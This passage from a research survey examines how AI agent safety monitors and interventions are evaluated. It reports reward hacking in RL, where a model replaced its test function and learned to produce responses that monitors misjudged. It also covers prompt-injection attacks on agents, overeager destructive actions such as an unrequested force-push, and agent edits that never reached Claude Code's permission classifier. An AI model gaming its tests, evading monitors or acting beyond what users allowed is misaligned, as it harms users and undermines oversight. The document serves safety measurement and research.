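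At a threshold of 0.9, the agents' bug-fix rate was 4 points higher than without a monitor. The monitor blocked three harmless actions in 50 tasks, which is unlikely to have caused the improvement. The gain is probably due to chance, which suggests that the 3.5-point loss at the lowest threshold could be too.

The gain in safety is much clearer. Attack success fell by 60 points (interval 46 to 74) at the lowest threshold. But the benefit depends on the threat, since the same monitor made no measurable difference against two colluding agents.

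Hagag and colleagues store every score, so a researcher can later calculate which actions another threshold would have flagged. That calculation can only approximate the threshold's effect. Suppose the monitor gave an action a score of 0.7 in a run with a threshold of 0.5. The harness blocked the action and the agent tried something else. With a threshold of 0.9, the action would have gone ahead, and the stored run doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

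Runs without a monitor, by contrast, correctly show where each threshold would first have intervened, but not what the agent would have done after the block. Rescoring them is therefore a good way to choose two or three promising thresholds to test live.

### Monitors that intervene during training

An intervention during training has more lasting effects, because it changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn a high reward more likely. If the reward has a loophole, the model may learn to cheat. A monitor can counter this by reducing the reward for suspicious attempts or by screening them, which means leaving them out of training.

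In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems. The model could exploit a loophole by replacing the function that tested its code. The monitors were probes and language-model judges, with thresholds that gave a 5% false positive rate on stored examples. The researchers trained the model ten times with each set-up, changing the order of the problems each time.

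The penalty has to make cheating less profitable than honest work. An attempt earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and the standard penalty was 3 points. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns on average

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, and the monitor wrongly penalises it 10% of the time, so it earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

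By the same arithmetic, honesty is the better strategy only if the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by more than 65 percentage points. At a false positive rate of 5%, the monitor must catch more than 70% of cheating and keep doing so as the model changes.

In practice, most training runs with a basic penalty from either a probe or a judge still ended in cheating, because the model learned to produce responses that the monitors misjudged. Its honest performance also suffered. After training with the judge, the model was only slightly better at the problems than before and far worse than a model trained without the loophole. After training with the probes, it was slightly worse than before.

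A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its value. Four judges did about equally well on stored responses, but the model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Artificial monitors with random errors and an accuracy of 70% or 90% worked at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate, probably because random errors contain no pattern for the model to learn.

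Light or rare penalties did not reduce cheating at all. Stronger penalties did, but in the harshest set-up 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues count these runs as failures, but a researcher who measured only successful cheating might count them as successes, much like an agent that is safe because it does nothing.

They then applied what they had learned to two other tasks. They lowered the thresholds, used easier problems, and either chose a more capable judge or used the probe for screening instead of penalties. In a medical advice task, the model could cheat by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Compared with training without a monitor, the improved judge reduced this cheating by 23.2 percentage points with no loss of performance, and the improved probe reduced it by 22.4 points with a loss of 1.2 points. In a task where the model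 wrote biographies and could cheat by inventing facts, the judge reduced cheating by 86.2 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9.

The lower thresholds produced more false positives than the original 5%. That rate can be acceptable during training, where a false positive spoils one practice attempt out of many thousands, but it could be unacceptable in a product, where each one interrupts somebody's work.

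### Attacks and useful work

Many live evaluations concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, popularised three measures for these tests:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share it completes when there is one.
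- **Attack success rate** is the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

*SecOPD* (2026) notes that the same run can count towards both utility under attack and attack success. For example, an agent can pay the user's bill and also send money to the attacker. The two rates therefore don't determine the share of safe completions, in which the agent completes the task and the attack fails. If the agent completes the task in a share *u* of runs under attack and the attack succeeds in a share *a* of them, the share of safe completions is at least *u* − *a* (or zero, if *a* is larger) and at most the smaller of *u* and 1 − *a*.

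*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three measures but uses harder tasks. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan based on what it finds. A defence can therefore do well on AgentDojo by making the agent stick to its first plan, or by ignoring every instruction in outside text. In AgentDyn's 60 tasks, the agent has to adapt its plan and follow some of these instructions, such as a request to log in before paying. The table shows results for five conditions with GPT-4o as the agent.

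| Defence | Completed, no attack | Completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything else. It blocked every attack but also kept the agent from completing any task, although on AgentDojo it had blocked almost all attacks while keeping utility high. PromptGuard2 seems not to reduce utility when there is no attack. Under attack, utility falls to 20.8%, because when PromptGuard2 detects an injection it discards the whole tool result, including any information the agent needs.

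It is harder to tell whether DRIFT is worth using. With it, between 26% and 27% of runs under attack were safe completions, in which users got what they wanted without harm. Without any defence, the share could be anywhere from 18% to 55%, so DRIFT may have raised or lowered it. Only a count of safe completions would settle the question.

Li and colleagues focused on older models such as GPT-4o because newer ones have probably learned in training to resist this well-known attack, which would leave less for the defences to prevent.

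They also told their agents to complete tasks without asking the user for confirmation, because agents often stopped to ask and then failed the task. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gives a similar instruction to Claude Haiku 4.5. With the default prompt, no attack on that model succeeded, but the agent often put off financial actions when the request lacked details, so some of its apparent resistance was probably inaction. The added instruction makes it easier to measure what the defence contributes, but it also makes the agent less cautious than the one people use. Testing with both prompts would show how much the instruction affects the results.

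Published results can also make a trade-off look better by mixing relative and absolute changes. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its monitor reduced attack success on AgentDojo and AgentDyn by 77.3%, while utility fell by 2.8 points. The 77.3% is a relative reduction, so attack success could have fallen from 40% to 9%, or from 4% to 0.9%. In the second case it would have fallen by 3.1 points, about as much as utility.

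### Two interventions with the same unsafe rate

Suppose researchers run an agent on the same 200 tasks three times, once without an intervention, once with intervention A and once with intervention B. For simplicity, suppose also that the agent does nothing unsafe in the runs it fails to complete.

| Condition | Completed | Completed unsafely | Safe completions | Unsafe share of completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
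| No intervention | 140 | 20 | 120 | 14.3% |
| A | 132 | 6 | 126 | 4.5% |
| B | 44 | 2 | 42 | 4.5% |

A and B have the same unsafe rate per completed task, but A produces three times as many safe completions. A paper that reported only the unsafe rate would make them look equally good, while one that reported only the number of unsafe runs would make B look better.

It helps to plot each condition as a point, with usefulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. Here usefulness is the share of all tasks completed safely, and safety is the share without unsafe behaviour.

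| Condition | Usefulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60% | 90% |
| A | 63% | 97% |
| B | 21% | 99% |
| Agent switched off | 0% | 100% |

One condition dominates another if it is at least as good on both outcomes and better on at least one. A dominates having no intervention, so a company that cares only about these outcomes should prefer A. A does not dominate B, because B is slightly safer. Moving from A to B prevents four unsafe runs and loses 84 safe completions, or 21 for each unsafe run prevented. That might be a good exchange if an unsafe run means a large fraudulent payment, but not if it means a badly organized folder.

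Even then, B would be a strange choice. If the company used A on a random third of the tasks and refused the rest, it could expect the same result as B: 44 completed tasks, two of them unsafe. On the plot, B lies on the straight line between A and an agent that is switched off. Refusing the riskiest two thirds of tasks, rather than a random two thirds, should do better than B.

The comparison also depends on how the horizontal axis measures usefulness. If it counted all completed tasks, safe or not, usefulness would be 70% without an intervention and 66% with A, and A would no longer dominate. Safe completions are the better measure if unsafe work has no value to the user. If unsafe work has some value, for instance because the damage is easy to repair, the total is also informative. Readers can draw either plot if researchers publish the counts of safe and unsafe completions.

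An intervention with an adjustable threshold has a trade-off curve, with one point for each threshold. If one curve lies above another everywhere, the first intervention is better at every level of usefulness. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much useful work a company is willing to lose. Zheng and colleagues plot utility against attack success for several monitors, with only one point for each. In such a plot, a monitor may appear safer than another, or appear to lose more useful work, only because its threshold is stricter. Comparing monitors at thresholds that lose the same amount of useful work is fairer.

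### The same tasks in both conditions

When researchers run the same tasks with and without the intervention, they can count the tasks whose outcome changed. Let *b* be the number of tasks the agent completed only without the intervention, *c* the number it completed only with it, and *n* the total. The estimated loss is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

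In the example, A reduced the number of completed tasks from 140 to 132. Suppose that with A, the agent failed 14 tasks it had completed without A and completed 6 it had failed. The 95% confidence interval for the change then runs from a loss of about 17 tasks to a gain of about 1. If the researchers treated the two conditions as separate samples instead of pairing the results by task, the interval would be about twice as wide, from a loss of 26 to a gain of 10.

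The same totals could also result from 34 lost tasks and 26 gained ones. The paired interval would then run from a loss of 23 tasks to a gain of 7. The net loss is still eight, but many more tasks changed, so chance could more easily have produced it. A table with only the totals doesn't show how many tasks changed.

On safety, suppose 15 tasks were unsafe only without A and one was unsafe only with it. The net fall of 14 unsafe runs has an interval from about 6 to 22. The evidence that A prevents harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces useful work, even though net differences of 14 and eight tasks may look similar.

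When very few tasks change outcome, the formula is unreliable, and it is better to reason directly from the changes. In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's test, only two tasks changed from unsafe to safe or halted, and none changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, two changes would both go the same way half the time.

Another experiment by Hagag and colleagues shows how much pairing can help. When a second model, without tools, summarised everything the agents' tools returned, the share of bugs fixed fell from 55.5% to 46.5%. The paired comparison gives a loss of 9.2 points, with an interval from 4.5 to 14, which is clear evidence that the intervention reduced the share of bugs fixed. A reader who saw only the separate confidence intervals for the two scores, 47% to 63.5% and 37% to 55.5%, could miss this effect because they overlap a good deal.

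The results of some tasks change between runs because the agent behaves differently each time. Researchers can estimate how many by running the agent twice without the intervention. If 20 of 200 results change between those runs, then 20 changes with the intervention are no more than would be expected without it. The live comparisons in *Agents' Last Doubt* include repeated runs of the unmodified agent in the same experiment.

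### How much repeated runs are worth

Repeated runs of the same task are not fully separate evidence, but researchers can estimate how much they are worth. Let *m* be the number of tasks, *k* the number of runs per task, and *r* the correlation between results on the same task. The runs are worth about

*mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent runs. For example, 100 tasks run five times with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 500 / 3, or about 167. If researchers treat all 500 runs as independent, their confidence intervals will be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

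Each additional repeat of a task adds less information than the one before. With ten runs per task, the same 100 tasks give about as much information as 182 independent runs, and no number of repeats can raise this above 200. Adding another hundred tasks is usually a better use of the budget than running each existing task five more times.

In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the differences on a task, not between the raw results. A task that is difficult in both conditions makes the raw results correlated, but subtracting one condition from the other cancels this difficulty. Whatever the correlation is, researchers can simply average the agent's results on each task in each condition, subtract one average from the other, and analyse the 100 differences.

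Prompt injection benchmarks can contain the same kind of repetition even when nobody reruns a task. AgentDojo's 949 test cases combine 97 user tasks with various attacks, so each user task appears about ten times. If results for cases with the same user task had a correlation of 0.5, the 949 cases would provide only about as much information as 176 independent ones. AgentDyn's 560 cases combine 60 user tasks with 28 attacks. If a defence blocks a tool that one user task needs, the agent will fail all nine or ten cases with that task, and these will look like separate failures. Cases with the same attack may also be correlated, so researchers need to allow for both kinds of repetition.

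The problem is most severe when the intervention acts during training. Each of Wong and colleagues' programming runs involved 400 training steps with 256 responses each, or 102,400 responses. But a model that has learned to cheat tends to keep cheating, so each run provides only one observation of whether a monitor prevents cheating. With ten runs per set-up, a monitor that prevented cheating in all ten could still fail in up to 28% of future runs.

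## Why have evaluations of one monitor disagreed so widely?

Published evaluations of Claude Code's auto mode have reported miss rates from 5.7% to 81%. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, and the rest from university researchers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) ran the same tasks on a newer version in November.

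In the table, "missed" gives the miss rate and "wrongly blocked" the false positive rate.

| Evaluation | Cases | Basis of the labels | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Apparently all counted as safe | Tool call | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Anthropic, March | 52 real overeager actions | An employee refused the action, or it drew a flag later | Action | 17% missed |
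| Anthropic, March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Unsafe by construction | Action | 5.7% missed |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 253 actions from 128 ambiguous tasks | Lists of permitted targets | Any action that changed something | 81.0% missed, 19.8% wrongly blocked |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 planted commands | Unsafe by construction | Command | 11% missed |
| Anthropic, August | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | Unsafe by construction | Attack | 7% missed |
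| Yang and colleagues, November | 76 actions from the same 128 tasks | Lists of permitted targets | Call that reached the classifier | 54% missed, 37% wrongly blocked |

Anthropic also changed the classifier's model and its input during the year, so some of the differences may reflect real changes in auto mode.

### Fifty-two real actions

The 52 overeager actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, so they leave out any damage that nobody noticed. If unnoticed actions are also harder for the classifier to recognise, 17% is an underestimate.

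In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code). The classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history stored on a server, although the request didn't mention force-pushing.

A miss rate of 17% is nine actions out of 52, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 9% to 30%, so the true rate on similar actions could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the published figure. Anthropic reports that the classifier's first stage alone missed 6.6%. No whole number of actions out of 52 gives that percentage, so Anthropic may have scored the actions more than once. Repeated scoring averages out the classifier's inconsistency, but the result still depends on which 52 actions were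 in the set.

The estimate for the synthetic attempts, which included web requests carrying sensitive data and code pushed to untrusted servers, is more precise, with an interval from 4.4% to 7.3%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It is more likely because sending secrets to a stranger is nearly always wrong, while deleting a branch is wrong only if the user didn't want it deleted.

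The 0.4% false positive rate corresponds to about 40 of the 10,000 calls. If some of those 40 were in fact dangerous, blocking them was correct and the true rate is lower. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 10,000 include file reads and other calls that never reach the classifier. If half of the calls never reached it, the rate among those it classified would be 0.8%.

### Actions that the classifier never read

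Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches. Some named an exact target, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, a reference answer listed the targets the agent was allowed to change.

The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus compared each with the reference answer and labelled 142 unsafe. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

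| Step | Unsafe actions | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 142 | – |
| Reached the classifier | 91 | 64% |
| Blocked | 27 | 30% |

Auto mode therefore caught 19% of the unsafe actions (64% × 30%) and missed 81%. The interval for the miss rate is 74% to 87%, after allowing for several actions coming from the same request.

The 51 actions that never reached the classifier were edits to files inside the project folder. Claude Code allows these edits automatically. Anthropic's reasons are that routine coding shouldn't have to wait for a classifier and that developers can review and undo the edits through version control.

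That is sensible for source code, but in this test the files represented a live system. The environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it edited the lists directly. Restoring a list's text would not necessarily undo the effects of the edit, such as a cancelled job.

Ji and colleagues point out that some real projects also control servers and data through files in the project folder. But the share of unsafe actions that bypassed the classifier probably depends heavily on the researchers' test environment. The tasks about stored files produced 49 of the 51 unread edits and 84 of the 142 unsafe actions. Without those tasks, the miss rate would have been 64%.

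Coverage explains only a small part of the gap between 17% and 81%. If the classifier had also read the 51 edits and blocked the same 30% of them, it would still have missed 70% of the unsafe actions. This 70% is more comparable to Anthropic's 17%, which also covers only actions that the classifier judged. Chance can't explain the rest of the gap, because even the lower end of the interval for 64 misses in 91 actions is about 60%, twice the upper end of the interval for Anthropic's 52 actions.

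The choice of unit also affected the false positive rate. When auto mode blocked a command to restart several services, the agent often tried restarting them one at a time, and each further block counted as another false positive. Restarts accounted for 13 of the 22 false positives.

Counting whole tasks avoids this. The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode and 38 with no permission checks. With one run per task in each condition, a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

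### Rules missing from the request

In November, Yang and colleagues recorded only calls that Claude Code submitted to its classifier, so the comparable figure for their 54% miss rate is the 70% from April. Their agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, proposed only 24 unsafe actions of this kind, and the classifier missed 13 of them. The interval runs from 35% to 72%, which is too wide to show whether auto mode had improved.

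The classifier also judged the same 24 actions two more times. It missed 10 in the first rerun and 16 in the second. The published miss rate could therefore have been 42%, 54% or 67%.

In both studies, the classifier blocked safe and unsafe actions about equally often.

| Study | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier read | 30% | 32% |
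| Yang and colleagues | 46% | 37% |

A monitor that blocked actions at random would produce similar results, probably because the classifier lacked the information that separated the two groups. Yang and colleagues examined 143 unsafe actions by Claude Code and two other programming agents, and found that 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results. For example, in some requests the user asks the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, without saying "my", but under the reference answer the agent may cancel only the user's own jobs.

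Ji and colleagues describe their labels as a mechanical application of the limits in each request, but the wording of these requests does not include the limit on ownership. Their human check could not reveal this problem because the person used the same reference answers as the model.

To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request and had the classifier judge the same recorded actions again. One rule allowed deleting only files that were in the development environment, owned by Alex, and part of the "auth" component. The classifier's misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2, and its false positive rate fell from 42% to 2%. Since the actions and their labels were unchanged, the added rule probably caused nearly all the improvement. Real users may write less complete rules, and with only 24 cases the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

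It is debatable whether the original misses were the classifier's mistakes. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the classifier should have blocked a vague mass deletion even without a rule about ownership, but it should also have blocked many of the deletions labelled safe in the reference answers. Without the ownership rule, a classifier could hardly catch the unsafe deletions and still allow the safe ones.

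Stating the rule also changed what the agent did. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with the rules included, Claude Code's agent proposed no unsafe actions, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. Without any unsafe actions, these reruns can't show how well the classifier detects them.

Another of their experiments shows that a miss rate can fall because the monitor's model refuses to judge actions. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier's model, misses dropped from 10 of 24 to 1. But Opus 5.5 had refused all 197 requests for a second-stage judgement, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 safe actions, false positives rose from 23 to 134.

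### Planted commands and human testers

Anthropic's August evaluation tested whether auto mode is safer than asking the user. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The company recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

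The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's catch rate did not change with session length.

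The comparison is strong because people and the classifier judged the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, although they knew they were being evaluated. The study didn't measure false positives, and Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If the study repeated a small number of commands, its 1,053 verdicts provide less evidence than verdicts on 1,053 different commands would.

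Auto mode's miss rate of 11% on these commands is within the range of 9% to 30% for the 52 real actions, so the two results are compatible.

Anthropic also studied real use. Between May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety system had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a working company database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

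This is closer to what users care about, but people chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. If it flagged more of them in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower even if the number of harmful sessions were the same.

A test of prompt injection produced the most impressive result, but the models resisted nearly every attack themselves, leaving almost nothing for auto mode to prevent. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode. According to Anthropic, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against its latest models with no permission checks.

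### Matching the figure to the question

Somebody who wants one number for auto mode first has to decide what they want to know.

| Question | Most relevant result |
|---|---|
| How often does it interrupt ordinary work? | 0.4% of tool calls, among Anthropic's employees |
| How often does it allow an overeager action? | 17%, with a plausible range of 9% to 30% |
| How often does it allow an attempt to leak data? | 5.7% of synthetic attempts |
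| Does it notice obvious danger more often than a person does? | Yes, 89% against 13.6% |
| Does it enforce a limit that the user has stated? | Usually, in 22 of 24 cases |
| Does it enforce a limit that the user has left out? | Often not, with 10 to 16 misses in 24 cases |
| How many unsafe changes get past the whole system on ambiguous tasks? | 81% in April, in an environment where file edits could do harm |

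The 7% miss rate on Apollo Research's attacks is useful mainly for measuring progress from the earlier 12%. Anthropic warns against treating it as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find failures.

None of these studies estimates the share of all dangerous actions in everyday use that auto mode stops. That would require labeling a random sample of real actions, including those that skip the classifier.

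### When losses multiply

The breakdown of the 81% multiplies two percentages. Caban applies the same idea to a whole evaluation, with a formula for its overall validity, meaning how well it measures what it is supposed to measure:

V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃.

The three factors are the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the judging. In Caban's example, an evaluation loses 30% of its "valid signal" through the tasks, 20% through the simulated users and 25% through the judging, which leaves at most 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). The example illustrates how several moderate flaws can together do more damage than any one of them suggests.

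For auto mode, multiplying the percentages is exact because each one is measured on the cases that the previous step passed on. Of 142 unsafe actions, 91 (64%) reached the classifier, which blocked 30% of them. The rates for the classifier's two stages can be multiplied in the same way. On Anthropic's real overeager actions, the first stage flagged 93.4% and the second upheld about 89% of those flags, so together they caught 83%.

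The calculation is invalid if the percentages come from different cases. Multiplying the 64% coverage in April by Anthropic's 83% detection rate gives 53%, but that number doesn't apply to any set of actions that anyone has tested.

Caban's factors measure different things, not successive shares of one quantity. V₁ is one minus a distance between the tasks in the test and an ideal set of tasks. V₂ measures how closely an agent's results with simulated users agree with its results with real ones. V₃ is a chance-corrected agreement statistic, such as Krippendorff's alpha. Caban calls the formula a conceptual model, not a proved theorem, and bases it on an analogy with how noise builds up in a signal. The formula also assumes that the failures at each stage are independent.

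V₃ falls when unsafe behaviour is rare, even if the judge is just as accurate on both safe and unsafe runs. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 90% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If half the runs are unsafe, Cohen's kappa between the judge and the truth is 0.85. If 1% are unsafe, kappa is 0.25. With the other two factors at 0.70 and 0.80, the upper limit on validity falls from 0.48 to 0.14. Caban recommends redesigning any evaluation with a limit of 0.30 or less, so an evaluation using this judge could pass or fail depending only on how common unsafe runs are.

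Errors at different stages can also cancel. If a difficult simulated customer lowers an agent's success rate by eight points and a lenient grader raises it by eight, the final score is correct. Errors within a single stage can cancel too. Caban cites Seshadri and colleagues' finding that simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so an average over both can be nearly right. Such a score is right by luck and might be wrong for the next agent. The formula doesn't distinguish it from a score that both errors shift in the same direction.

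Errors can reinforce each other when the stages share a bias. If models from one developer write the tasks, play the users and judge the results, a preference for long answers could affect every stage. Caban warns that the true validity may then be lower than the product of estimates taken from other evaluations.

Caban doesn't calculate the product for any existing benchmark. Of the four benchmarks considered, three use fixed rules for grading, so there is no second judge whose agreement could be measured. The fourth uses a model for part of its grading, but nobody has published a comparison of the model's grades with people's.

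Even with all three factors, the product could not be used to correct a score, because none of the factors measures whether errors raised or lowered it. If an agent scores 80% in an evaluation with a validity of 0.42, its true success rate could be above or below 80%, and multiplying the two numbers to get 34% would not correct the score.

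## How can researchers tell whether the pipeline itself works?

A pipeline can produce plausible scores even when one of its parts is broken. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes a case from 4,320 runs on TAU-bench's shop tasks. The benchmark's grader resets the database, carries out the correct actions in it and doesn't restore the agent's version. This is harmless if the harness uses the first score, but Chen's harness scored each run again after the session ended, when the database already held the correct solution. The agents appeared to succeed in 94.3% of runs, but when Chen replayed their actions on a clean database, the rate was 65.5%. The correction lowered the agents' scores by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent came first.

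An agent that did nothing would have passed the same faulty database check, and researchers know in advance what score such an agent should get.

### Tests with a known answer

The table lists six tests of this kind.

| Test | Expected result | What another result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | Fails every task that requires work; safe label | The grader passes empty work, or the harness did not reset the environment |
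| A scripted correct solution | Passes every task; safe label | A tool is broken, the task is impossible or the grader is too strict |
| A scripted unsafe action | Unsafe label; the action appears in the monitor's input | The labelling script overlooks the damage, or the action bypasses the monitor |
| A monitor that always flags, and one that never does | Detection and false positive rates both 100%, or both 0% | The code mishandles runs without a score |
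| Shuffled labels | Detection rate about equal to the false positive rate | The code uses the wrong labels, or the monitor is recognising the task |
| The same condition run twice | No difference beyond chance | The model, environment or grader changed in between |

*Anchor* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, reports ideal results on the first two tests. On all 300 tasks, its scripted solution scored full marks and the untouched environment scored zero.

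These results show that the grader distinguishes perfect work from no work, but most real runs fall between the two. *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of environments based on Indian office work, also has a careless scripted agent that reads all the material but makes two slips. This agent still scores 80% on the public tax tasks. If an intervention made a perfect agent equally careless, its score on those tasks would fall by only 20 points.

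The scripted solution should use only the tools that the agent has, as in *AGIBenchmark* (2026). A script that edits the database directly would succeed even if the agent's tools were broken. If the same person writes the solution and the grader, they may misunderstand the task in both. To check for this, a reviewer worked out the answers to 40 of the tasks in *Navital Gym* by hand and agreed with the script on all of them. It is also worth running the correct solution with the monitor on. If the monitor blocks a necessary step, no agent can finish the task that way, however well it recovers from blocks.

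A scripted unsafe run should contain one fault and otherwise be correct. In *Signed RL Environments* (2026), one script moves every program to a new access key but leaves the leaked key active. Another writes correct code, never tests it and reports that the tests passed. Every such script has to score zero, and the paper lists which part of the grader produces the zero. Without that detail, researchers might think the grader had detected the planted fault when the script had failed because of a misplaced file. A grader can also avoid relying on the agent's report. In *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), the grader works outside the agent's environment and compares results with hidden correct values, so a false report that the tests passed does not affect the score.

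For the branch task, the unsafe script would delete all thirty branches. The labelling script should mark the run unsafe, and the text the harness sends to the monitor should contain the delete command. If both are true and the monitor still gives a low score, the error is in the monitor and the pipeline has measured it correctly.

The always-flagging and never-flagging monitors test the code that calculates the rates. If the always-flagging monitor gets a detection rate of 97% instead of 100%, the code is probably counting runs without a score as misses. When a monitor blocks everything in a live evaluation, any unsafe action that still happens must have bypassed it, as file edits did in Claude Code's auto mode. A monitor that scores every action but never blocks should give the same results as no intervention. If the agent completes fewer tasks with it, scoring may be delaying the agent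 so much that it runs out of time.

### Shuffled labels and repeated conditions

Shuffling means assigning the existing labels to runs at random. The earlier example had 10,000 runs, 100 of them unsafe, and a monitor that flagged 585. After shuffling, its detection rate and false positive rate should both be about 6%. With only 100 unsafe labels, a single shuffle could easily give a detection rate anywhere from 1% to 11%, so researchers should average over many shuffles. If the average stays near 90%, the code is still using the original labels or comparing the monitor with itself.

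Shuffling labels only among runs of the same task tests whether a monitor responds to what the agent did or only to the task. In Prasad and colleagues' study, a monitor could have caught most of the reward hacking by looking only at the task. Shuffling within each task would leave both of that monitor's rates unchanged, while a monitor that responds to the agent's actions would do worse.

Running the same condition twice shows how much results vary when nothing has changed. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested a tool that gives a coding agent feedback after a failed first attempt. The tool can't affect first attempts, because they happen before any feedback. Yet even at a temperature of zero, first-attempt results changed between pass and fail from the runs without the tool to the runs with it on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) for one model and 104 of 820 (12.7%) for another. Causes found in the logs included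 a web server that started too late for the agent's request, a command that hit its 60-second limit in only one run, and files that were listed in a different order.

If the 113 changes were independent, the two success rates would rarely differ by more than about two percentage points. But *WatchPoint* warns that differences of six points in its final scores can arise by chance. This is partly because the benchmark skips the rest of a project after the agent fails a task, so one late server can cause it to skip many tasks.

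Repeating every condition is expensive. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each unmodified agent three times and most of its modified agents once, then compared the effects of the modifications with the variation among the three runs. This is reasonable if the modification doesn't make results more variable, but a monitor that makes random errors might well do so. Three runs also give only a rough measure of variation. For a single setting, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the measured one.

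### Planting faults in the grader

Chen also checked how well such tests work by breaking the grader in 21 ways. For example, some versions passed every run, some ignored the database, and some gave verdicts that depended on the order of scoring. Chen tried each version on TAU-bench's shop tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial set, which made 63 combinations of grader and task set. The broken grader demonstrably behaved differently from the original in 57 of them, and eight checks together caught 54 of those 57.

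Three of the checks were known-answer tests: a run that accomplishes nothing, a correct solution, and a correct answer in an alternative form. The other five tested whether scoring changes anything it shouldn't, for example by scoring the same run twice and comparing the verdicts and the database. In all three misses, the grader suppressed its own error messages, so the check for errors recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. A check that could not run should therefore count as a warning.

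Chen wrote both the defects and the checks, so 54 out of 57 isn't an estimate of how many unknown faults the checks would find. None of the checks could detect a grader that is too lenient about numbers. The method also did not transfer to a second benchmark with different software.

### Reading transcripts with a question in mind

Unlike scripts, real agents often behave in ways researchers don't expect, so researchers also have to read transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for reading them.

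Researchers start with the purpose of the analysis, which may be to learn whether scores reflect the agent's ability, whether that ability would carry over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous. The purpose determines which errors matter most. Someone looking for deleted databases can check every hit by hand, so the search should miss as few as possible, even if it produces many false alarms. Someone estimating how much tool failures reduce success has to keep both misses and false alarms low.

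Next, researchers should confirm that the transcripts contain the necessary evidence, such as the agent's full instructions.

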